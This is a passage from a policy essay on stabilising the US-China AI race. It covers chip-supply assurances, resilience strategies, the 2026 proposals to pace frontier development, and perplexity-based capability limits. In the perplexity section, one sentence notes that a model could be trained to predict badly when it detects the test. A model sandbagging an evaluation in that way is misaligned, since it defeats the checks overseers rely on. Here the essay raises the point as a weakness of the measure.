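Another approach is to make broken promises less dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks they trust each other too little for this to be enough, so he also calls for better intelligence on rivals' progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. Countries would disperse and protect their data centres and prepare society to cope with AI-enabled attacks. He compares the result, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", to the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack.

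Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also relies on resilience, along with ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. If one country suddenly gained a decisive advantage, its rival might not have time to adapt, and leaders might still attack if they merely expected this to happen.

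For a chip buyer, resilience would mean holding a reserve of chips. Suppose the supplier keeps its promise with probability *q*, and the reserve is worth 20 to the developer if the promise is broken. Complying in the race-or-comply model is then worth 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*), and a developer with a 0.5 chance of finishing a race complies if *q* is above 0.38, instead of 0.58 without the reserve. But if the reserve also raises its chance of finishing to 0.7, the developer races unless *q* is above 0.73. A reserve therefore helps only if the developer can't easily use it for training. The supplier could allow stocks of chips that run existing models well but are poor at training new ones.

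### The 2026 pacing proposals as an offer

In late 2026 the heads of two American developers called for limits on their own industry, though not as an offer to China. Such limits could help a country that supplies chips promise that its own developers won't exploit another country's restraint, which is the hardest promise for it to make.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, evaluator access.

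In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems could build better ones. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company has also delayed training its next model. The delay is six weeks or more, according to Parekh.

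An equal wait would slow the faster country more. Suppose American developers produce a new generation every six months and Chinese developers every nine, and the wait adds three months to each. The Americans would go from 2 generations a year to 1.33 and the Chinese from 1.33 to 1, so the American lead would grow half as fast. If only the Americans waited, their lead would stop growing. China could therefore gain something from a mutual wait even without more chips, but it would need a way to check that American developers were also waiting. Evaluators inside the American companies might provide evidence of this if China trusted them.

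Amodei opposes a general pause and wants the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while it negotiates. China would face a slower rival but would still be short of compute. A stronger offer would let any Chinese developer that accepted the same wait and evaluators keep renting some compute. Anthropic's own delay would do little to reassure Beijing, because it doesn't prevent the company from speeding up later or bind its competitors.

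Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

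Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in four would score 4, and a better model would score lower. Two governments could run the same test on the same secret text, which makes the measure attractive for an agreement. But a developer could train a model to predict badly when it detected the test, and the score doesn't measure what a model can do with tools.

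Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a developer that broke it. Denying chip licences could penalise foreign developers that broke the limit. American developers would have to face a comparable loss of compute for breaking it, or China would reasonably see the limit as one more way to hold it back.

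American developers have so far accepted only voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. That month, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged Washington and Beijing to discuss slower development. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it can't show that either country is keeping to a limit.

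### Would assurances reward defiance?

A supplier that offers chips to a developer because that developer is racing gives others a reason to race. After China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, the United States let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again, and other governments may have concluded that such pressure can win concessions. Patell and Guest also worry that a country able to make binding promises could come under pressure to make unreasonable ones.

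They reply that the United States would offer assurances because it benefits from making a very destructive war less likely, much as it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. This is a good answer on war, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race first and bargain later. A chip supplier could weaken that incentive by basing each developer's allowance on how much training it was doing before the offer, so that a sudden increase wouldn't raise the allowance.

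A harder problem is that the next government may ignore the promise, as the United States did when it left the Iran agreement in 2018. Congress could put the terms of supply into law, which a new president couldn't cancel alone. At the moment, though, Congress is doing more to make threats last. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill is likely to prohibit sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Such a law would also stop a president from offering those chips in a bargain. Without a law on supply, a president can still make a short deal that provides chips each quarter in exchange for restraint during that quarter, so the developer has to trust the present administration for only three months at a time.

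Assured supply might also give China time to build its own chip industry, after which the threat would no longer work. But cutoffs also encourage self-sufficiency, probably more strongly. By Egan's figures, China is already investing close to $100 billion through its national chip fund, and it will probably keep doing so whatever the United States offers. An assurance can't prevent this, but it could secure a few years of restraint while Chinese developers still want American chips. The United States can expect less restraint in return the longer it waits to make the offer.
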